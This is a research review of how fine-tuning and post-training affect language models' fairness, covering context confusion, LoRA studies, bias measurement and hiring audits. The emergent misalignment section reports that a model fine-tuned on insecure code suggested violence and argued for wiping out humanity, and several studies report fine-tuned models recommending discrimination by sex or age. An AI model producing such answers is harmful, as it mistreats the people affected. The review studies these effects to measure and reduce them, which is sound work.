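| Model | Before fine-tuning | After breeding data | After research data | After risky-acts data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 34.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
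| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 29.2% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 43.6% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% | 51.1% | 3.4% | 0.9% |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B answered the mentorship question with a long list of safeguards. Afterwards it gave a short paragraph that allowed sex to affect eligibility in some circumstances, including where it affects "reproductive status". The judge objected to that and to the missing safeguards, so a model might score badly just for being brief. The last two columns help to rule out this simpler explanation. The published training answers about research data and risky acts are also brief, yet those datasets hardly changed the results on gender.

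The damage was also easy to miss, because no model's rate of misaligned answers on three general alignment tests rose by more than 1.6 percentage points after training on the breeding data. A developer who relied on those tests would probably have approved all four models.

However, the rates in the table are for questions designed to resemble the training examples, so they do not measure how often the models would give unfair answers in normal use. Rewording the questions lowered the rate substantially for the Qwen models, though it stayed well above its original level, and lowered it less for the Llama models. Shared vocabulary therefore explains only part of the effect.

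The researchers also looked for context confusion in Dolly, an existing dataset that developers use to train models to follow instructions. They picked out 391 examples that involve comparing several options and choosing among them, such as which foods to eat on a low-carbohydrate diet. They then wrote matching questions about groups of people. One was whether to prioritise older or younger applicants in a fair hiring decision that avoids age stereotypes. Qwen3-8B originally replied that age should never be a factor. After fine-tuning, it recommended younger applicants, saying they were less likely to hold age-related stereotypes.

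Training on these examples increased unfair answers more than training on 391 random examples from Dolly did. This is closer to what might happen in a company, which could fine-tune an assistant to choose between suppliers or machines and later find managers asking it about job applicants. The experiment shows that ordinary datasets contain examples that can cause the problem. But a developer would normally train on the whole dataset rather than only its comparisons, and the experiment doesn't show that training on all of Dolly would have the same effect.

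### Why the behaviour carries over

Bakman and colleagues explain the effect by the way a model represents questions internally. Inside the network, a question becomes a list of numbers, h, which a layer multiplies by its weights, W. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW, the layer's output changes by

h(W + ΔW) − hW = hΔW

Fine-tuning applies the same weight change, ΔW, to every question, so questions with similar representations have their outputs changed in similar ways. Suppose the model represents a breeding question as (3, 1), a mentoring question as (3, 2) and a cookery question as (0, 2). If fine-tuning adds half of the first number to the output, the output rises by 1.5 for the breeding and mentoring questions and stays the same for the cookery question. The breeding and mentoring questions share the feature that the first number measures, so a change meant for one also affects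 the other. An old bias can survive fine-tuning when the new examples lack its feature.

Real networks have many layers and are not linear, so the researchers tested the idea directly. The breeding and gender questions had much more similar representations than unrelated questions did, and fine-tuning moved those representations in similar directions. The researchers then averaged the changes in the training questions' representations and added that average to the original model's representations of the test questions. This alone produced many more misaligned answers than adding a random change of the same kind.

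In another experiment, the researchers made the two sets of questions less alike during training by subtracting part of the average representation of the test questions. Misalignment fell substantially in most cases. The models still learned from the training examples, though not quite as well. Their average training error fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 in ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the similarity is a cause of the misalignment and not just a side effect.

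*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in larger models. The researchers fine-tuned models with 32 billion weights, mostly on harmful data such as risky financial advice. The models' representations of training and test questions again moved in similar directions. Representations that overlapped more before training also tended to move more similarly when measured at the last word or symbol of each question.

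### Which remedies worked

Developers often try to protect a model during fine-tuning by mixing in examples of safe answers to many kinds of harmful requests. In the privacy version of their test, Bakman and colleagues added between 500 and 4,000 such examples to the 1,000 about research data. Misalignment did not fall steadily as they added more, and it stayed high even with 4,000. General safety data helped the Qwen models a little on gender equality but did not eliminate the problem.

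Adding a few good answers from the affected domain worked far better. Twenty-five answers to questions about gender equality eliminated the effect on the remaining questions, and the privacy version needed 50. Putting between 2 and 32 good examples in the prompt, without changing the fine-tuned model, removed nearly all the misalignment, except in Llama-3-8B on gender equality. A general instruction to consider the context was unreliable and sometimes made the Llama models worse.

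It can be hard to know which domain needs corrective examples. The developer of a general assistant cannot foresee every use, but an employer that plans to screen applicants already knows to include fair hiring examples. The employer should still test the fine-tuned model on questions from another source, because the corrective examples and test questions in these experiments came from the same set.

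### Ordinary conversations and computer code

Bakman and colleagues designed their main datasets to cause a problem, whereas Taraghi and colleagues tested the effects of data that developers already use. They fine-tuned four models, with 7 to 8 billion weights each, on about 20,800 examples from one of two popular collections of conversations. After discarding models that failed or could no longer hold a sensible conversation, they had 235 variants to compare with the original models.

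The study covers LoRA and three other low-compute ways to fine-tune a model. IA³ learns numbers that strengthen or weaken some of the model's internal signals. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning leave the network unchanged and train a sequence of artificial "words" that the model receives with each request.

They measured fairness with 15,876 questions from a shorter version of BBQ, a question-answering benchmark. The model should decline to answer the "ambiguous" questions because they lack a necessary fact, which the "clear" questions supply. The table shows the average change across the four models in one matched set of experiments, which used one of the datasets and five passes over the examples.

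| Method | Correct answers, ambiguous | Correct answers, clear | Size of bias score, ambiguous | Size of bias score, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA³ | 0.0 points | 0.0 points | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LoRA | −5.9 points | +0.2 points | +0.007 | 0.000 |
| Prompt-Tuning | −9.4 points | −12.5 points | −0.040 | −0.001 |
| P-Tuning | −21.6 points | −9.6 points | −0.002 | +0.021 |

The full set of variants showed much the same pattern. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning significantly reduced accuracy on both kinds of question, LoRA did so only on the ambiguous ones, and IA³ had no significant effect. The most damaging methods account for only about 2% of the adapter files that Taraghi and colleagues collected. The results also depended on the starting model. Qwen showed no significant change on any of the four measures, while a quarter of the Llama variants lost 30 points or more on the ambiguous questions.

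P-Tuning's results show how a bias score can hide a change in a model's answers. The model in the earlier BBQ example declined 800 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, picked the stereotyped person 140 times and the other person 60 times, and scored 0.08. If fine-tuning made it decline only 600, and pick the stereotyped person 240 times and the other person 160 times, the score would still be 0.08 because the two counts would still differ by 80. But the model would give 100 more stereotyped answers.

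Averages across groups can hide losses in the same way. Accuracy fell furthest on questions about sexual orientation and nationality, which had been among the starting models' strongest categories. On ambiguous questions, the most favourable changes were for age, which had been among their weakest. If accuracy falls by 18 points in one of nine equally weighted categories and doesn't change in the others, the average falls by only 2 points. A company that checked only the average might dismiss that drop as noise, even though the model had become much less reliable for one group.

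These results show that ordinary data does not guarantee a fair model, but they are weaker evidence that the data *created* a bias. A model that declines less often has become less cautious, which is different from acquiring a new prejudice. Taraghi and colleagues also fine-tuned 96 models on programming exercises. Fairness again tended to fall relative to the starting models, and code and conversation had similar effects. This suggests that the more likely cause is the fine-tuning itself, which may disrupt what the model learned in earlier training.

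### Emergent misalignment

Harmful training data can affect a model's behavior far beyond the subject of the data. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical, legal and financial advice.

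Emergent misalignment differs from context confusion in cause and scope. The insecure code was itself flawed, so a competent reviewer could have rejected it, whereas the breeding advice was sound. Emergent misalignment also affects many subjects, while context confusion mostly stayed within the matching domain. Earlier work had found that different harmful datasets changed a model in nearly the same internal direction, with similarities above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. For context confusion, Bakman and colleagues found that the directions for gender, privacy and physical safety were almost unrelated to one another.

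Data that appears good may have broad effects as well as narrow ones. Zhang and colleagues trained some models on the human-written answers to chemistry questions that readers had rated highest, and others on those rated lowest. The low-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the high-rated ones also caused some, across a broad range of questions.

Early studies of emergent misalignment typically combined all kinds of bad behaviour in a single rate, which says little about discrimination. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately in eight open models, after fine-tuning each on 13 datasets. For discrimination, they used 400 ambiguous BBQ questions about race, class, gender, religion and sexual orientation. They calculated the change in each behaviour as

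Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after it. The result is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that fine-tuning used up.

Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original research, but the average change in discrimination was 0.18. For a model that gave discriminatory answers 10% of the time before fine-tuning, that would mean an increase to about 26%. A standard test for emergent misalignment can therefore miss a large change in how a model treats groups of people. Averaged over all 13 datasets, the change in discrimination ranged from almost zero in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.70 in Ministral-3-14B, and overall susceptibility had no clear relationship to model size.

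"Discrimination" has a broad meaning in this test, however. The judges had to treat any unsupported choice of a group as stereotyping, even if it went against the stereotype, so a model that guessed more often would get a worse score, as in the study by Taraghi and colleagues. The result for insecure code also lacks a close comparison, because its control shared less than 5% of its prompts. For the other 12 datasets, the researchers trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in misalignment overall.

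Those controls are also evidence against the broadest version of this view, that almost any fine-tuning makes a model less fair. The training was fairly gentle (one pass over the data at a low learning rate), which may partly explain why the results were better than those of Taraghi and colleagues.

### How much a reader can tell from the data

Automated screening does poorly on data designed to look harmless. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), fine-tuning on innocuous-looking examples shifted models' preferences, and the rate at which one model favoured Ronald Reagan rose from 9.4% to 98%. Checks based on keywords and meaning could not distinguish such data from normal data. A method that predicts a model's behaviour before training did better. It forecast that a preference for pandas would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and the preference actually rose to 30%. These experiments have not shown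 that the method can predict discrimination against a protected group.

*Position* (2026), by Biderman, Khan and colleagues, argues that this is a general weakness of fairness research. Researchers can measure a model's bias after training and try to reduce it, but they have no theory that predicts the bias from the dataset. Bakman and colleagues likewise conclude that a model's behavior is difficult to predict by inspecting its training data alone.

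Their own experiment suggests that a thoughtful reader can still anticipate this kind of harm fairly well. They chose animal breeding because they expected, correctly, that selection by sex would be harmful if a model applied it to people. The screening failed because it judged each example only in its own context. A reviewer who asks where else the model might apply the same rule is more likely to notice the danger. Reading the data also remains the simplest way to find missing groups and openly prejudiced labels, so it is still worth doing even though it isn't enough on its own.

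### From answers to decisions

Bakman and colleagues tested only small models, so it is uncertain whether the largest ones would confuse contexts as easily. The tests of emergent misalignment included models with up to 70 billion weights. The two newest models in that study changed least, although for one of them this may be because LoRA could not be applied to much of its unusual architecture. The main evidence for context confusion also relies heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which wrote the training examples and test questions and judged the answers. If these models make the same errors about what counts as unfair, the results will reflect those errors. Moving the threshold for misalignment from 70 to other values between 50 and 90 changed the rates but not the overall pattern, so the choice of threshold is a lesser concern.

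The larger uncertainty is whether a model that gives unfair answers also makes unfair decisions. A model that recommends younger applicants in general might still give equal scores to two résumés that differ only in age, while a model that states the principles of equal treatment might score them differently. A paired audit of such résumés before and after fine-tuning would show whether a particular model's decisions had become less fair, but these studies asked models questions instead.

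A model that an employer has fine-tuned on its own hiring decisions may also be less prone to context confusion, because it has been trained on thousands of hiring examples. In Bakman and colleagues' tests, 25 to 50 good examples from the domain where the model would be used were enough to protect against it. The risk is probably greater when a company fine-tunes an assistant for another purpose and its staff then use it to compare applicants. Hiring examples don't offer this protection if they are unfair.

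## The view that fine-tuning often leaves fairness intact or improves it

Sceptics accept that fine-tuning can make a model less fair, but they doubt that it usually does and have a plausible reason to expect it to improve fairness. A language model that has not been trained on a lender's records may rely on stereotypes from its pretraining text to predict who will repay. Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples gives it better evidence, such as how income and past debts relate to repayment, so it can rely less on the stereotypes.

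An early test by Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), reported in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, fits this explanation. They asked GPT-3.5 to predict from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. With instructions alone, the model had an equal-opportunity gap of 48.3 percentage points between men and women. Leaving sex out of the records reduced the gap to 27.3 points, which suggests that the model had been using sex directly. Fine-tuning on the full training set, with sex included, reduced the gap to 7.1 points. A small neural network trained on the same data had a gap of 12.3 points.

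Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that fine-tuning had a moderate benefit and that conventional classifiers remained fairer. Their results are more favourable to fine-tuning, with fairness gaps similar to those of conventional classifiers and sometimes smaller.

A starting model can also have a small gap between groups because it predicts poorly. On a German credit dataset, GPT-3.5 rated almost everyone a good risk, so it treated men and women nearly alike. If fine-tuning teaches such a model to reject some applicants, a gap may well appear, and it would count as amplification in a comparison with the starting model.

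### Fine-tuning against examples in the prompt

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, using three public datasets on income, reoffending and payment defaults. Each dataset records two protected traits, which makes six tasks. For each task, they measured the selection-rate gap, the equal-opportunity gap and the average of the two equalized-odds gaps, giving 18 fairness comparisons.

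For the baseline, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 16 labelled examples in the prompt with each case it had to predict, and left its weights unchanged. They tried eight ways of choosing the examples, such as balancing the groups or deliberately reversing some labels. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the whole training set. Fine-tuning was significantly fairer than prompting in 13 of the 18 comparisons.

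Some of the fine-tuned models had an extra advantage because the researchers had cleaned their training data. One cleaning method weakens the correlation between the protected trait and the label, another removes the parts of other features that are associated with the trait, and a third alters the recorded trait. Cleaning reduced the gaps by about 40% on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy fell by just over 2%.

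The table shows selection-rate gaps in percentage points. The first four columns of figures are for GPT-4o-mini. The last two are averages for four conventional classifiers, including logistic regression and random forests, before and after the researchers applied established bias-reduction methods.

| Task | Instructions only | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, cleaned data | Conventional | Conventional, corrected |
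|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 26.2 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 10.4 | 18.1 | 10.8 |
| Income, race | 21.3 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending, sex | 23.6 | 13.1 | 22.4 | 9.4 | 28.4 | 12.7 |
| Reoffending, race | 60.8 | 38.9 | 43.2 | 13.8 | 28.7 | 11.6 |
| Default, sex | 8.7 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Default, age | 1.8 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning narrowed the gap on five of the six tasks compared with the same model given only instructions. On the sixth, default by age, the gap rose from 1.8 to 5.7 points. This is good evidence for the sceptics because it compares a fine-tuned model directly with its starting model.

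Fine-tuning's advantage over prompting with examples is less certain. Without cleaning, the fine-tuned model had a wider selection-rate gap than the prompted one on three of the six tasks, so much of fine-tuning's advantage on this metric came from the cleaning. Cleaning did not always improve fairness either. On the default task, it raised the equal-opportunity gap between the sexes from 0.6 points to between 2.4 and 3.4, depending on the method.

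Prompting was a weak baseline, since the corrected conventional classifiers also beat it in 13 of 18 comparisons (72.2%), the same share as fine-tuning. Fine-tuned language models had smaller average gaps than those classifiers in 11 of 18 comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Fine-tuning also cost about $8 and took just over an hour for each task and method, so an organisation with ordinary tabular records has little reason to prefer it on grounds of fairness.

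A fine-tuned model can be fairer than its starting model and still be more unequal than its training labels, as the invented Lender A's model was. Comparing fine-tuning with prompting therefore does not show whether fine-tuning amplified the bias in the data. It may have done so in predictions of reoffending. Fine-tuning reduced GPT-4o-mini's racial gap from 60.8 to 43.2 points, but conventional classifiers trained on the same records had a gap of 28.7 points without any correction. Qwen's gap was 22.9 points after ordinary fine-tuning, so the records alone do not explain GPT-4o-mini's result, and some of its bias probably remained from earlier training.

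The labels in these datasets are also outcomes, such as whether a customer defaulted, rather than the past decisions of managers or loan officers. The results may not carry over to a model fine-tuned on prejudiced decisions, which would be learning from worse evidence.

A smaller study of housing for homeless people found that fine-tuning could either widen or narrow differences in accuracy between groups. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict which of four levels of housing a nonprofit's clients would reach. They measured how far each group's accuracy was from the overall accuracy. When the model had only structured records, such as age and past placements, fine-tuning raised its overall accuracy from 23% to 70% but widened the average difference from 1.2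 to 7.1 percentage points. When it also had summaries of outreach workers' notes, fine-tuning narrowed the average difference from 3.9 to 2.1 points.

The notes may have given the model information about individual clients, so that it relied less on patterns that fit the majority. But the dataset had only 471 clients, with about four men for every woman. The researchers kept 15% for testing, which is about 70 people, perhaps 14 of them women, spread over four outcomes. A different prediction for one or two women could have changed the result considerably.

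### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Sceptics also cite research on whether LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, makes models less fair than full fine-tuning does. A small adapter might learn the majority's patterns but lack the capacity to learn a minority's. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, using four models that are all now old. They fine-tuned two language models, Llama 2 and Mistral, to detect hate speech in short posts, and two image models to classify faces by sex or age. They then compared accuracy and errors across the groups that the posts targeted or the photographs showed.

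One study found that LoRA did not consistently reduce fairness. In a smaller image model, LoRA made age predictions less accurate for Black people, the group with the worst results, and widened an error gap affecting Asian people in sex classification. Neither problem appeared in a larger image model with the same data.

A translation test compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. Turkish has gender-neutral pronouns, so a model translating into English has to choose between "he" and "she". After fine-tuning on balanced translations, the models used both about equally, which supports the view that fine-tuning can leave fairness intact or improve it. After fine-tuning on translations that matched occupational stereotypes, they reproduced the stereotypes heavily, though Llama 2 did so less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. This second result shows how easily a model learns a bias when every example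 contains it.

Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reached a more worrying conclusion in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*. To reduce toxic completions of sentences about women and sexual minorities, they fine-tuned models on harmless ones. Full fine-tuning removed most of the toxicity, but LoRA with a low rank left much of it. They also trained models to classify reviews and other short texts as positive or negative, with one part of the data in the minority. In one test, GPT-2's accuracy gap between majority and minority was 11.5 points using LoRA with a rank of 2 and 2.1 points with full fine-tuning. For OPT 1.3B, a newer model, the gaps were 3.8 and 3.4 points. The researchers generally ran each experiment only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

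The two studies are easier to reconcile if a small adapter changes a model less. It would then leave more of the starting model's bias in place when the new data would correct it, as in the toxicity experiment, but add less bias when the new data is biased, as in the stereotyped translations. The effect of rank is less certain, because Ding and colleagues found that rank made little difference once the adapter was large enough to learn the task.

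*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues, 2025) reused Ding and colleagues' procedure and obtained consistent average results for both methods. But all these tests mainly compared one way of fine-tuning with another. If LoRA and full fine-tuning both widened a gap by 10 points, LoRA would appear not to harm fairness. Taraghi and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with their starting models and found a loss with LoRA on ambiguous questions.

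### Comparing a model with the wrong data

Some reports of amplification may come from a poor choice of comparison. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, demonstrated this with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written prompts. They asked it for pictures of people in 62 occupations and compared the share of women with the share in training images whose captions named the same occupation. They defined amplification for each occupation as

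A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training images. The formula measures how much further the generated pictures are from an equal split.

For engineers, women appeared in 25% of the training images (T) and 10% of the generated images (G). These shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. But the prompts never mentioned gender, while many of the training captions did. People who write captions are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the images of female mechanics had captions that stated gender, compared with 30% of those of male mechanics. Among the training images of engineers whose captions did not mention gender, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images, so by that comparison the model did not amplify the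 bias.

Seshadri and colleagues then made the training captions and the prompts progressively more alike. The table shows average amplification for one version of the model.

| Comparison | Amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions that do not mention gender | 4.35 points |
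| Captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure is low partly because many of the captions specified a gender. For captions that did not, amplification was 2.05 points, so the mismatch caused most of the original effect but not all of it. Whatever the cause, users still see 10% women among the engineers the model draws, because they tend to write short prompts that do not mention gender.

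The same mistake is possible with a fine-tuned decision model when the test applicants differ from those in the training data. Suppose an employer's managers shortlisted experienced applicants from groups A and B at the same rate, but favoured group A among new graduates. In the employer's records, 80% of applicants in each group were experienced. The employer fine-tunes a model that copies the managers' shortlisting rates exactly, then tests it on a graduate recruitment round in which only 20% of applicants are experienced.

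| Applicants | Shortlisted in A | Shortlisted in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| New graduates | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Training records, 80% experienced | 58% | 54% | 4 points |
| Test applicants, 20% experienced | 52% | 36% | 16 points |

The managers would have produced the same 16-point gap with these applicants, so an auditor would be wrong to compare it with the 4-point gap in the labels and conclude that the model had quadrupled the bias in its data. The auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing the model with the managers separately for each type of applicant, or by recalculating the gap in the labels using the test's mix of applicants.

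A mismatch can also hide amplification. If fine-tuning doubled the gap among graduates to 40 points, but 95% of the applicants in the test were experienced, the overall gap would be only 2 points, and the auditor would think the model had halved the bias.

Li and colleagues found that the mix of people in a test can substantially change the measured bias. They tried the same prompting methods on two samples of the income data, one with equal proportions of each group and income level and one with the natural proportions. The average selection-rate gap between men and women was 7.4 points in the balanced sample and 16.2 in the natural one. The equal-opportunity gap hardly differed (9.3 and 8.9), presumably because it compares only high earners and so doesn't depend on their share of the sample. For race, both gaps were larger in the natural sample. Li and colleagues suggest that balanced tests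 explain the favourable results of earlier prompting studies.

Mismatched data cannot explain all the evidence of amplification, because Hall and colleagues found it even when they set the bias in the images themselves. A model that chooses the most likely answer can also widen a gap even among the applicants in its training records.

### What a reassuring average can hide

The averages that sceptics cite can hide losses for particular groups, as they did in Taraghi and colleagues' tests. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues also found uneven results when they trained a separate copy of a model on the posts about each group and then combined the copies' weight changes. The combined model was fairer than a fully fine-tuned one for five of seven gender groups but only three of eight racial groups. Some of the groups were also small, with 114 posts about non-binary people compared with 2,057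 about women. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) also reports that ordinary LoRA tended to favour the majority in medical data that was 90.3% non-Hispanic and 4.3% Hispanic.

Testing each group separately may not be enough either. Ding and colleagues note that their results for race and for religion might not hold for combinations of the two, such as Asian atheists. They also caution that finding no evidence of unfairness does not prove that a model is fair.

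Leaving fairness intact can also mean leaving an existing bias in place. *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (2026) found that fine-tuning speech-recognition models had a negligible effect on the differences between groups of speakers, even with a training method meant to reduce them. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that models gave some demographic groups more expert answers than others, and that instruction tuning mostly preserved the ranking of the groups. In both studies, the people at a disadvantage before fine-tuning were still at a disadvantage afterwards, though a sceptic could count these as cases in which fine-tuning did no harm.

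Selective publication could distort the evidence in either direction. A striking new harm makes a more interesting paper than a finding of no change, so the literature may exaggerate how often fine-tuning causes problems. But researchers who propose a remedy also have a reason to publish when it works. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) reports that training on a purpose-made dataset raised one model's resistance to biased prompts from 54.7% to 88.9%. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Burrell and Skalski, 2025) reports that its methods can effectively eliminate significant bias without giving developers access to people's protected traits. These results show what fine-tuning can achieve when fairness is the aim, but they are poor evidence about what happens when an employer simply trains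 a model on its old decisions.

The sceptics' case is weakest where the training data records discrimination. A model that is "no worse than the data" does not amplify bias by Dehdashtian and colleagues' definition, but it will still reject the qualified women whom an employer's managers rejected. These women may even be worse off than they were under the managers. Managers differ, so a woman rejected by one may succeed with another, but if the employer uses one model for every vacancy, she may be rejected each time she applies.

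## Hiring: does post-training reduce or enlarge discrimination?

The best-known hiring program that learned from past applications is one that Amazon abandoned. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, says that from 2014 a team at the company built software that gave applicants one to five stars. The team trained it on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The Week's *Amazon axes ‘sexist’ AI recruiting tool* reports that the system marked résumés down for women's colleges and phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Programmers only partly removed the bias. The Arab News (2018) version of the Reuters story, under the same headline, adds that the technology was producing almost random results when Amazon shut the project down. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

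Amazon's tool was not a fine-tuned language model, and there was no earlier model to compare it with. The press reports trace its bias to the résumés it learned from, but they give no selection rates for men and women, so they do not show whether the tool amplified the bias in Amazon's records or only reproduced it.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many companies and government agencies use general language models without training them further, although business secrecy makes this hard to confirm. When an employer does this, the last training to affect an applicant is the developer's post-training. Researchers can measure its effect by having the model assess the same applicants before and after post-training.

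### Ten models before and after post-training

The largest such comparison, an audit from May 2026, covers 29 language models and 177 occupations that account for nearly half of US employment. The researchers generated 100 candidates for each occupation, drawing their education, experience and skills mainly from US labour statistics. They made eight versions of each candidate's résumé, one for every combination of gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and disability (disabled or not), and stated these traits outright.

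Each model then compared 400 pairs of applicants per occupation, or 70,800 in all, and had to answer "1" or "2". The applicants in a pair always had different qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effect of each trait:

log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = β₁(female) + β₂(Black) + β₃(disabled) + qualifications + position

Each term is the difference between applicants i and j. For example, "female" is 1 if only applicant i is a woman, −1 if only applicant j is, and 0 if both or neither are. If β₁ is zero, gender does not affect the choice.

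Twenty of the 29 models had been post-trained. The researchers matched ten of these with their pretrained versions, and the table shows the results for each pair. The last column converts the results into the chance that a model chooses an applicant with the trait over an otherwise equal applicant without it.

| Trait | β in pretrained models | Change after post-training | Increase | Chance of being chosen |
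|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | +0.101 | 396% | 50.6% → 53.2% |
| Black | 0.019 | +0.077 | 413% | 50.5% → 52.4% |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.053 | 152% | 49.1% → 47.8% |

Post-training enlarged all three effects. Given a man and a woman with equal qualifications, the pretrained models chose the woman 50.6% of the time and the man 49.4%, a gap of about 1 percentage point. Post-training widened the gap to about 6 points.

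The matched models come from three families (Llama, Qwen and Olmo). The margins of error account for differences between occupations but not for the small number of models, so the averages may not hold for models from other developers.

### Large percentages from a small base

The 396% increase is measured against pretrained models that barely responded to anything in the résumés. Traits and qualifications together explained almost none of the variation in those models' choices. The 20 post-trained models scored 0.29 on the same measure, where 0 means no explanatory power. A model that chose candidates at random would show no discrimination in this test, but it would be useless for hiring.

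Post-training also made the models respond much more to qualifications. The effect rose by 352% for a year of education, 326% for a year of work experience, 310% for general skills, and 249% for grades. These increases are comparable to those for gender and race and larger than the increase for disability, though the effects of technology skills and grades rose less than those of the other qualifications.

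Dividing each trait's effect by the effect of a year of education adjusts for this general change. The table shows how many extra years of education would affect a model's choice as much as each trait does.

| Trait | Pretrained models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +1.2 years | +1.3 years |
| Black | +0.9 years | +1.0 years |
| Disabled | −1.6 years | −0.9 years |

On this scale, the advantages for female and Black applicants hardly changed, and the penalty for disabled applicants fell by almost half. The figures for pretrained models are imprecise because each is one small number divided by another, but using work experience instead of education gives a similar pattern.

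Both calculations are correct. The first shows that a disabled applicant is more likely to lose to an equally qualified rival after post-training, so the decisions have become more unequal. The second concerns the cause, and suggests that post-training may have strengthened preferences the pretrained models already had, as part of teaching them to compare applicants at all. Itzhak and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for cognitive biases.

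The post-trained models penalized disabled applicants most when résumés gave the least information. Résumés from applicants with no work experience also lacked the descriptions that revealed their skills. For these applicants, the disability effect grew from −0.072 to −0.121, while the advantage for women shrank from 0.136 to 0.096. This resembles what economists call statistical discrimination, in which an employer who knows little about a person relies on assumptions about the person's group. The disability penalty was also larger in occupations that employ more disabled people, so the models were not just copying employment patterns.

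Human employers appear to discriminate more against disabled applicants than the post-trained models. In the 169 field experiments the researchers used for comparison, employers responded to disabled applicants at 0.59 times the rate for others. The equivalent figure for the models is about 0.94. The comparison is rough because the employers were deciding whether to contact applicants, while the models were choosing between two applicants.

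### Disability in the post-training data

To explain why disability fared worse than gender and race, the researchers examined the training data for Olmo 3, a model whose developer makes that data public, and found that disability was underrepresented. One post-training dataset contains about 2.15 million examples, of which 110,295 concern safety. The researchers used language models to find the safety examples that mentioned gender, race or disability, then those about how people in these groups should be treated, and finally those that argued for their equal standing. Human annotators agreed with at least 98% of the labels they checked.

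They also changed one applicant's stated trait, kept everything else the same, and used the models' internal activity to measure how far the change moved the model towards choosing that applicant. Post-training lowered this measure most for disability.

These findings make it plausible that developers teach their models to be careful about race and gender but neglect disability, though they do not prove that this neglect caused the penalty. The pretrained models already penalised disabled applicants. A lack of corrective examples would explain why post-training did not remove that penalty, but it is a weaker explanation for why the penalty grew. The penalty could have grown because the models came to respond more strongly to everything in the résumé. The count also covers only the safety examples, so it leaves out anything the model learned about disability from the other two million examples.

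The data also comes from one model family, although the penalty appeared in models from several developers. A better test would post-train the same pretrained model twice, once with extra examples about disability, and compare the hiring decisions. If the shortage of examples causes the penalty, adding more should shrink it.

### Older applicants

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found that post-training also worked against older applicants. They tested ten open models from ten developers, each before and after post-training, on vacancies in 76 occupations that mostly require a degree. Each model saw a vacancy and two short profiles and chose which applicant to interview. The researchers varied one applicant's name to suggest race and sex, and the graduation year to imply an age below 35 or above 45, while keeping the rest of the profile and the rival the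 same. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the applicants' order half the time.

The table shows how much each signal changed the applicant's callback rate, in percentage points.

| Signal | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Black rather than White name | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Female rather than male name | +2.0 | +3.1 |
| Older rather than younger | −2.1 | −5.7 |

The 3.6-point fall for older applicants was also the most consistent change. Eight of the ten models became less favorable to them, including Granite 4, which went from no age gap to a 10-point gap. The other two, Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5, became slightly fairer to older applicants.

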